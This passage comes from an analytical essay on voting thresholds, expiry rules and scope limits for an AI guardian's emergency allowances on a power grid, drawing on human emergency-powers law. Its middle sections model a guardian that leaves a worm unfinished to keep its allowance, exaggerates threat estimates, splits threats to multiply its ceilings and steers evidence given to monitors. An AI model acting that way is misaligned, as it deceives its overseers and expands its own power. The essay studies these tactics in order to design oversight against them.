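| Grant | Length | Approval needed | Votes, panel of 15 | Votes, panel of 5 |
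|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional | 12 hours | None | – | – |
| First | 3 days | Majority | 8 | 3 |
| Second | 3 days | 60% | 9 | 3 |
| Third | 3 days | 70% | 11 | 4 |
| Each later one | 3 days | 80% | 12 | 4 |

With five members, the threshold rises only once. After that, two members can end the response, so one mistaken member and one bribed member are enough. On the larger panel, it takes four members to end the response.

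The escalator works in a legislature because the opposition gains something by ending the emergency. A panel appointed by one company has no opposition, and raising the threshold from 8 votes to 12 changes little if all fifteen members have the same employer and read the same briefing. Some seats should go to people who bear the burden of the quarantine, such as the grid's operators, and others to people who would suffer most from the worm, such as hospitals.

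Suppose fifteen members vote on an unnecessary renewal, and each has an even chance of wrongly approving it. If they judge independently, the renewal passes half of the time under a simple majority and less than 2% of the time under an 80% majority. If they all follow the same briefing, it passes half of the time under either threshold.

The higher threshold also stops some renewals that people need. If the threat is real and each member has a 90% chance of recognising this, an 80% vote still fails about 6% of the time. The worm with a two-week repair would need two such votes, so there is about an 11% chance that the panel would release it before the repair was ready. The overseers can reduce this risk by using the earlier periods to hand the quarantine over to the operators. If the operators have taken charge of the isolated computers by day nine, a failed vote ends the guardian's permission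 but leaves the quarantine in place.

The threshold could also rise with the running total of units instead of the number of days. Suppose a simple majority is enough until the guardian has used 30,000 units. The guardian would reach that first step after about 19 days at 1,536 units a day, but after three days at 10,000 a day. This favours a restrained response. It also makes the renewal rule depend on the impact measure, which may be wrong, so the overseers should keep a time limit, perhaps a month, after which the threshold rises anyway.

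Whichever rule they choose, someone may try to return to the lowest voting threshold by declaring a new threat. Ackerman prevents this by lowering the threshold only as slowly as it rose. If an emergency lapses when renewal needs 80%, a new one also needs 80%, then 70% after two months, and so on. For the grid, each step down would take three days. A guardian that had just lost a vote about the worm could not declare a "network anomaly" the next morning and get the same units by a simple majority.

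This rule makes the grid vulnerable to a second, unrelated emergency soon after the first. A flood might arrive when every grant needs twelve votes. An exception for plainly different threats seems reasonable, provided someone outside the panel decides what counts as different.

### Fresh evidence and the guardian's own case for renewal

The notices that renew American emergencies mostly restate the original threat. Before renewing a guardian's allowance, the panel should see evidence collected since the last vote. The faster the threat changes, the more recent that evidence needs to be. If a worm doubles every six hours, an estimate of its spread that is h hours old may be wrong by a factor of 2^(h/6), which is 2 after six hours and 16 after a day. For such a worm, the panel could refuse any estimate more than six hours old.

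As with the exit test for a tier, the panel needs evidence of what the worm would do if the guardian lifted its measures. One way to get it is to connect a few of the isolated computers to one another in a sealed test network and see whether the worm still spreads among them. The panel should also see the running total, what the last grant achieved and whether it was used for another purpose, as when President Truman's emergency over the Korean War later became the basis for an unrelated embargo on Cuba.

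The guardian will often know more about the worm than anyone on the panel, so barring it from the discussion would make the decision worse. But letting it argue for its own renewal is dangerous, because it may gain from a larger allowance and it chooses what to report. Governments are in the same position, and in Ackerman's scheme the opposition committees let the executive state its case but take away its control of the documents.

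The same division could work here. The guardian hands over its complete records and answers factual questions, such as how many computers it isolated and which of them reinfected others, but makes no recommendation. The separate monitoring system estimates the threat, and one panel member is assigned to argue against renewal and may question the guardian and see any record. The facts the guardian chooses to present can still mislead the panel, so the panel should sometimes ask it questions that the monitoring system can already answer.

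### When a vote cannot take place

If renewal requires a fixed number of votes from all the seats on a panel, rather than a vote by telephone among whoever is available, an attacker can block it by cutting members off. For example, if a third renewal needs eleven votes out of fifteen, cutting off five members is enough. Each seat should therefore have a named substitute who lives somewhere else and uses a different communication network.

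Some constitutions address the same problem. In Germany, a joint committee of the two legislative chambers can act if the full chambers cannot meet. A commission on the continuity of the US government suggested an amendment that would let Congress fill vacant seats temporarily during an emergency. A guardian's overseers could name a small standby panel in advance. Because a small panel is easy to capture, it should be able to extend the current tier only once, for perhaps 24 hours, and never to raise it.

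If nobody can reach the standby panel either, the allowance falls one tier at each expiry, as it would with any absent overseer. If silence counted as consent, anyone, including a faulty guardian, could keep the guardian's powers high by preventing the vote. Germany's "state of defence", a state of emergency for armed attack, has a milder form of this fault because it continues until a majority of both chambers votes to end it.

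The panel will also feel pressure to change the voting rule during a crisis, for example by cutting the threshold to a simple majority when a vote looks likely to fail. Albert and Roznai's *Emergency Unamendability* discusses whether constitutions should forbid their own amendment during an emergency. A ban stops leaders from exploiting the crisis, but it also stops them from repairing a rule that the crisis has shown to be unworkable. The paper notes that President George W. Bush's approval reached 90% after the 2001 attacks, so even a very high threshold might not have prevented an amendment then.

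Rome's experience suggests delaying changes to the expiry rule, but here the delay can apply only to changes that loosen it. During an emergency, the panel may shorten a grant, shrink it or raise the threshold, but it may not loosen the rule. If the standby panel proves too small or its 24 hours too short, the grid will have to get through that emergency under the existing rule.

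## Whether the structure itself pushes towards larger allowances

Requiring fresh evidence and rising majorities for renewal limits a raised allowance only if somebody wants it to end. The guardian may gain from keeping it, because with more units it can stop more threats. The people who run the guardian may also gain, because a larger allowance makes it more useful to them. These two pressures need different remedies. The figures for the grid and its guardian in this section are again invented.

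### A guardian that gains by not finishing

Suppose the guardian has almost beaten the worm, and the raised tier will close once the ordinary 100 units a day are enough to contain the remaining infected computers. Isolating four computers takes 96 units a day and isolating five takes 120, so the guardian keeps its raised allowance if it leaves five infected.

A guardian that cared only about preventing damage could have a good reason to do this. Let q be the chance that a second threat arrives that only the open tier could stop, v the damage that stopping it would prevent, and c the expected damage from leaving the first threat alive. If the guardian finishes the worm, the tier closes and the second threat costs q × v on average. If it leaves the worm alive, the cost is c. It therefore gains by not finishing when

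q × v > c

Suppose the chance of a second threat in the next ten days is 20%, and stopping it would prevent $10 million of damage. Leaving the worm alive for those ten days costs $1 million on average, mostly because it might escape from quarantine. Then q × v is 0.2 × $10 million = $2 million, so the guardian gains $1 million by leaving the worm alive. With these values of v and c, it gains whenever the chance of a second threat is above 10%.

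When the ten days are over, the guardian faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it never finishes removing the worm. Shorter grants hardly help, because even over three days the chance of a second threat is about 6.5%. That makes q × v about $0.65 million, while leaving the worm alive costs only about $0.3 million.

The overseers also have to count the guardian's own mistakes. If there is a 1% chance over the ten days that the guardian misuses the open tier and causes a $200 million blackout, keeping the tier open costs another $2 million on average. The total cost is then $3 million for a benefit of $2 million, so the tier should close. A guardian that trusts its own judgement leaves out this risk, so it can disagree with its overseers even though both want to prevent as much damage as possible.

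Turner's impact measure, attainable utility preservation, can add to the pressure because it penalizes an AI for losing abilities as well as for gaining them. In his off-switch example, an AI with a 5% chance of staying on gets a scaled penalty of 0.1 if it shuts itself down. A guardian that finishes off the worm is also penalized, because its tier closes and it can then do less towards almost any goal. A fixed expiry date removes most of this penalty, since the tier then closes on the same day whether the guardian finishes or not.

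### An allowance for one threat only

If the raised allowance covers only the worm, the guardian gains nothing by not finishing the job, because it could not use that allowance against a later flood.

The table shows how the sum changes with the scope of the allowance. It assumes that 20% of second threats would strike the same region and respond to isolation, and that 10% would do their damage within half an hour.

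| What the overseers allow | Chance of a second threat that only the open tier could stop | q × v | Gain from not finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tier covers any threat | 20% | $2.0m | $1.0m |
| The tier covers any threat that isolation can stop in the same region | 4% | $0.4m | −$0.6m |
| The tier covers any threat, but a new one can open in half an hour | 2% | $0.2m | −$0.8m |
| The tier covers this worm only | 0% | 0 | −$1.0m |

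The two middle arrangements work only because leaving the worm alive is expensive. A careful guardian might isolate five infected computers so well that c falls to $0.1 million, and it would then gain by not finishing under either arrangement. Only the last arrangement works however small c becomes.

The drawback of limiting an allowance to one threat is that the guardian has to respond to a real second threat with its ordinary allowance until the overseers approve another grant. If they answer in half an hour, a second worm that doubles every six hours grows by about 6% in that time, which seems worth accepting. If they take 12 hours, it quadruples, and keeping a tier open looks much more reasonable. Fast decisions are therefore useful even when the allowance covers only one threat.

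Somebody also has to check that each action serves the named threat. This is fairly easy when the guardian isolates infected computers, because a separate monitoring system can list them and the software that enforces the allowance can refuse orders to isolate any others. It is harder when the guardian tries to isolate healthy neighbouring computers as a precaution, because the same order would also protect them against a different worm.

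### Overstating the threat

A guardian with an allowance for one threat can still gain by exaggerating it. At hour 48, containing the worm takes 6,144 units. Under the proportional rule, a 5% chance of losing a million machine-hours allows 5,000 units, so the guardian has to stop and ask. If it reports 6.2% instead, the rule allows 6,200 units and the guardian can go ahead.

The overseers would find it very hard to catch an exaggeration this small. Even with a record of what followed each warning, they would need about 1,300 outbreaks to tell whether the guardian's 6.2% warnings come true 6.2% of the time or only 5% of the time. They won't have that record, because when the guardian stops a worm, nobody learns how bad the worm would have been.

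Fixed tiers reward exaggeration most just below a boundary. A guardian with an honest estimate of 9,000 machine-hours can add 1,000 and raise its daily allowance from 100 units to 1,000. A guardian with an honest estimate of 5,000 would have to double it to get the same result. Reviewers could look for too many estimates just above a boundary and too few just below it. A guardian that knows about this check can spread its estimates out, but it gives up some of the gain.

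Having a separate system make the estimate removes most of the problem, but the guardian may still influence the evidence that system receives. For example, if the guardian scans the most suspicious computers first, an early count will make the infection look more widespread than it is. The overseers can test for this in drills with simulated outbreaks of known severity. A capable guardian may recognise a drill, so a good result is only modest evidence.

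### Splitting one threat into several

When each threat has its own allowance, a guardian can get a larger total allowance by finding more threats. If it reports one worm in three regions as three worms, it gets three ceilings of 100,000 units, which together exceed the 120,000 needed for a blackout.

Below the ceiling, the flattening rule rewards splitting threats and the stepped rule can reward merging them, as the earlier comparison showed. Only the proportional rule rises with the loss and never rewards either. To reward neither, a rule must give two threats together exactly the sum of what it gives them separately, and an increasing rule can do that for every pair of losses only if it is a straight line through zero. This advantage is easy to overlook because the proportional rule is also sensitive to bad estimates.

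A single ceiling on the total allowance stops the guardian from adding up separate ceilings for separate threats. Letting it hold only one provisional grant until a person has reviewed that grant stops it from collecting one for each supposed threat. Neither rule protects the time limits. When the worm's allowance is about to expire, the guardian could report a "new strain" and start again from the first day. The worm may really have changed, so the overseers can't automatically refuse. They could treat threats as one if the same response would stop them or if they would cause the same loss, and let the official who certifies when a threat has ended decide whether they qualify.

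### Whether power corrupts a machine

Goertzel considers the worry that his AI Nanny would drop its goals and become a dictator. He replies that power's tendency to corrupt people is a fact about human psychology, not a law of intelligent systems. He argues that an AI built as a rational, goal-directed system, which people aren't, has no reason to turn selfish or greedy unless something in its design inclines it to.

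He may well be right, but the guardian in the model is neither selfish nor greedy, and its goal never changes. It leaves five computers infected because that is the best way to prevent damage under its rules, and a kinder guardian with the same goal and beliefs would do the same. So his reply does not remove the pressure towards a larger allowance.

The counter-argument is that almost any capable AI will seek power and resources, because they help with almost any goal. Goertzel discusses a version of this argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and answers that it is mainly evolutionary. He thinks it applies to an AI that competes for survival with others of similar strength, and the nanny would have no such rivals. But the guardian in the model has no rivals either, and it would still gain by keeping its tier open even if the second threat were a storm.

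The counter-argument is too strong if it means that a guardian will always struggle for more permission. A larger allowance can't hurt a guardian that is free to leave it unused, so the guardian has a reason to accept one if it gives up nothing to get it. How much it will give up depends on numbers that designers can change without changing what the guardian wants. In the model, it will accept up to q × v of damage from the worm, which is zero if the allowance covers only the worm.

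Goertzel's design would strengthen the pressure towards larger allowances. One of the nanny's goals is to block any new technology that could stop it from achieving the rest of its goals, and such technology could include a better monitoring system or a new kind of off-switch. A guardian should not have a goal like this. Goertzel also says that people should get a feel for how a nanny behaves before they give it too much power.

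### Operators who keep raising the limit

Turner credits the AI safety researcher Abram Demski with the objection that raising an AI's allowance in steps invites abuse by greedy people. Each time the AI does a little more and nothing goes wrong, another step looks harmless.

Operators might go too far even if they understand the risk, because they may not bear its full cost. Suppose each step prevents another $1 million of damage a year but adds a 1% yearly chance of a $200 million blackout, which costs $2 million a year on average. The step is a net loss overall. But if the company that runs the grid would pay only a quarter of the blackout's cost, its own expected loss is $0.5 million, less than the $1 million of damage prevented, so it takes the step. If the next step has the same costs and benefits, the company takes that one too.

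Experience corrects this slowly. If the chance of a blackout is 1% a year, the company has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. At 5% a year, it still has about a 60% chance. Ten years without a blackout are little evidence of which figure is right, and in the meantime they make anyone who wants to stop look timid.

Turner keeps the procedure anyway because he sees no automatic way to find the lowest level that is both useful and safe without building in judgements about what is valuable. He also thinks small steps are better than a method in which nobody knows beforehand how much impact the AI will have. That seems right, and the overseers can remove much of the temptation by writing down the stopping point before the first step. If the guardian has to contain a simulated worm on 256 computers, they stop at the first allowance that lets the guardian succeed. Anyone who wants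 a larger allowance then has to argue for a new task.

### "If you build it, they will come"

Ackerman raises a similar objection to his own plan for emergency powers. Officials now deal with nearly all disturbing events through the ordinary criminal law. If they had an elaborate emergency system, he writes, talk of emergencies would become a normal part of government, and officials would use the system for "middling crises" too.

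He also describes what restrains American officials without such a system. In quiet times, judges and legal scholars say that emergency powers are unconstitutional except in the most extreme circumstances, and the resulting doubt makes officials cautious. Judges are flexible in a real crisis, but they spend the next decade or two regretting it, and the old suspicion of emergency powers returns.

The equivalent in the grid would be a guardian with 100 units and no higher tiers. Suppose that getting it more units takes a special meeting and new software, which cost $500,000. With tiers, it takes a form, which costs $10,000 to fill in. Every fault where more units would save between $10,000 and $500,000 is then treated as an emergency, and such faults are far more common than dangerous worms. Each one also gives operators practice in asking for more units and overseers practice in agreeing.

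Ackerman replies that the old cycle works only in a society lucky enough to face serious emergencies once or twice in a lifetime. If attacks recur every few years, the next one comes before the courts have repaired the damage from the last. The choice for a guardian AI also depends on how often threats recur. If a grid's overseers expect a dangerous worm once in fifty years, they might do better without tiers. If they expect one every year, they would have to improvise repeatedly without tiers, and a written tier with an expiry date is probably safer than the accumulated improvisations.

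Ackerman's essay also describes an emergency power that went unused. The Emergency Detention Act of 1950 let the US government detain people during an "internal security emergency" if it had reasonable grounds to believe they would probably commit espionage or sabotage. He thinks a president could have stretched it to take domestic Communists out of the ordinary criminal courts. No president did, even though the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and links to some Communist cells in America, and Congress repealed the law in 1971. Officials do not always use the powers they have, though one unused law is thin evidence about how often they do.

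### No emergency tier at all

The rival to a tiered design is Gross and Tushnet's proposal that officials should break the law openly in a crisis and answer for it afterwards. Gross (2003) develops this in more detail in *Chaos and Rules*, arguing that emergencies call for extraordinary action, that constitutions have never done much to stop governments from taking it, and that what the law permits in an emergency tends to remain legal afterwards. A US Senate committee reported in 1974 that nearly 470 pieces of emergency legislation were still in force after four decades of almost continuous emergency.

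Gross's own example is a bomb in a shopping centre and a suspect who will not say where it is. He wants the ban on torture to stay absolute, but he expects the police to use torture anyway and wants them to admit it publicly. The public then decides whether to force the officials to resign, prosecute them, sue them or approve of what they did. Approval could take the form of a law that protects the officials from punishment, though the victim may still receive compensation. Officials cannot know the public's response beforehand, so breaking the law is always a risk, which is meant to make them hesitate.

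In this version, the grid's guardian has 100 units a day and no rule for getting more. If the worm outgrows that, an official lifts the limit, publishes the decision at once and faces an inquiry. The guardian never has permission to exceed its limit, so the earlier objection to letting a machine break its own limit does not apply.

The design deals well with middling crises. An official who lifts the limit for a worm in 256 computers can be fairly sure that the inquiry will approve, whereas one who lifts it for a broken pump can't. But the design also discourages acting early, when a guardian can do the most good with the fewest units. At hour 24, if there is only a 10% chance that the worm will cause a major loss, an official who acts will look foolish nine times out of ten. If he waits 12 hours for better evidence, isolating the infected computers for a day takes 1,536 units instead of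 384. The inquiry would have to judge him on what he knew at the time, and that is often difficult.

Relying on an official to lift the limit also leaves out preparation. Staff can rehearse a 10,000-unit tier, but they are unlikely to rehearse something the rules forbid. And if no rule sets how far the official may lift the limit, no ceiling protects the grid from a mistake.

Ackerman replies that the proposal offers a choice between oppression made normal by law and a lawless police state. He fears that open lawbreaking would cause more panic and lead to permanent arbitrary rule. He also argues that established democracies don't need to take this risk, because terrorism does not threaten their survival. But he accepts that Gross and Tushnet are right to fear that emergency powers could become normal.

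The claim about survival does not apply to a guardian, because a guardian exists to handle threats that may be as bad as any a society could face. The worry about escalation applies more strongly, since an official who breaks the limit gains control of a far more powerful tool than a police force. But Gross's premise that written limits fail in a crisis is weaker for a guardian, because software, unlike a constitution, can refuse an order, provided the officials giving the order don't control the software.

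The grid's overseers can keep both the tiers and the most useful part of Gross's proposal. They would set the tiers and an absolute ceiling, and require the official who opens a tier to answer for it by name in a public review after every use. An official could still lift the limit for a broken pump, but would be embarrassed to defend that decision in public.

### What happens when governments use emergency powers

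The only large body of evidence on whether emergency powers tend to grow comes from human governments. That evidence is relevant here only by analogy, and much more to the guardian's operators than to the guardian.

Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode while under a state of emergency. That increase is relative, so if the chance of erosion were 4% in an ordinary year, to take an invented number, it would be 7% in an emergency year, and erosion would still be unlikely.

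*When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, covered sixty democracies over the same years and gave 59%. The direction is the same in both versions, but a figure that changes this much between drafts is not a precise measurement. The main difficulty, which the earlier title hints at, is that a state of emergency can be a symptom of democratic decline as well as something that makes it worse. A leader who already means to weaken the courts has a reason to declare an emergency, and some of the 75% will come from leaders like that.

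Lührmann and Rooney use Turkey, which international observers no longer consider democratic, as a warning in their article for general readers, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*. They describe American democracy as much more robust but think that President Trump's declaration raised real risks there too.

The Israel Democracy Institute compared five countries that had been stable democracies and then became much more autocratic. Emergencies contributed through formal emergency powers, through extraordinary powers that worked the same way without the name, and through talk of urgency that made particular measures seem necessary. All five countries had declined, so the comparison can show how emergencies do harm but not how often. Its warning about powers without the name matters for a guardian because operators who dislike the conditions on a tier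 can get the same units by raising the ordinary allowance.

Hungary shows how quickly a time limit can be removed. On 30 March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, its parliament let the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, rule by decree indefinitely. *Pandemic Backsliding*, from V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy, rated 48 countries at high risk of democratic decline during the pandemic. That was a forecast, so it doesn't show that all 48 declined.

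In *Emergencies* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compare emergency provisions across the world's constitutions, about nine in ten of which contain some. Among natural disasters of similar severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. They had not expected this, and they think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. They also found that the effects on basic human rights were worse where an emergency was easier to declare. Countries with strong emergency powers may differ in other ways that lead to more deaths, such as having weak public services. Still, this is the closest evidence there is for Ackerman's warning, and it suggests that the conditions for opening a tier matter as much as the size of the allowance.

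### Powers that came back

Some emergency powers did end. The Roman dictators before Sulla left office within six months, and every nationwide US terror alert ended within 30 days. In both cases, a fixed limit or an obvious end date helped.

France is a more interesting case because its rules are so loose. Article 16 of its constitution lets the president take whatever measures the circumstances require, and he decides whether the threat qualifies and how long the emergency lasts. According to Ackerman, a president has used it only once, when Charles de Gaulle faced an attempted military insurrection in Algeria in 1961. Critics objected that he kept the powers for months after the attempt had failed. But he did give them up, and by 2004 none of his successors had used the article. Almost nothing in the text restrained them, and it is hard to say what did, so designers can't copy it.

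Emergency measures may also become milder over time. Gross quotes Justice William Brennan of the US Supreme Court, who said in 1987 that after each security crisis the United States had regretted restricting civil liberties and then made the same mistake in the next one. But Gross also cites Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who saw a general improvement in the protection of liberties in wartime, and Jack Goldsmith and Cass Sunstein, who argued that Americans now accept fewer restrictions than they once did because they recognise past mistakes. If these writers are right, a society can learn to use a smaller tier each time. The grid's overseers could look for this by comparing the units the guardian used in each emergency with the units reviewers later judged necessary.

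### The ratchet

The economist Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of governments giving back only part of the powers they gain in a crisis. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he argued that the US government grew sharply in wars and depressions and shrank afterwards, but never to the size it would otherwise have been.

Gross's examples of this pattern include the growth of presidential power in the Depression and the Second World War, the rise of the British cabinet in the First World War, and the creation of the US Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of 2001. He concedes the main objection, which is that executive power would have grown without any crises because modern societies have become more complex and their citizens expect more from government. Some of what looks like a ratchet may therefore be a steady trend that crises only made visible. He still thinks that emergencies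 produced sudden leaps.

For a guardian, even a small leftover can add up. Suppose that each emergency raises the allowance tenfold and that afterwards the overseers take back 90% of the increase. The ordinary allowance goes from 100 units to 1,000 and then back to 190. If the next emergency raises it tenfold from there, it goes to 1,900 and back to 361. In general, after n emergencies the ordinary allowance is

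100 × 1.9ⁿ

After eleven emergencies it is more than 116,000 units a day, above the original top tier, although the overseers reversed nine-tenths of every increase.

The ordinary allowance grows this fast because each tier is calculated from its latest value. If the tiers keep their original sizes and each emergency permanently adds 90 units, the ordinary allowance after eleven emergencies is 1,090. That is still too high, but it is a hundredth of what it would be if the tiers grew too. The overseers should therefore fix the tiers in absolute units. Anyone who proposes an ordinary allowance above 100 should also have to justify the whole difference from 100, including the parts that earlier panels approved.

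A guardian that behaves well makes this harder. Gross quotes John Stuart Mill's warning that in an advanced country a good despotism is more harmful than a bad one, because it makes people more passive. Mill thought the mild rule of Augustus prepared the Romans for Tiberius. After a guardian has handled eleven emergencies without a serious mistake, few overseers will want to spend a meeting arguing about 90 units.
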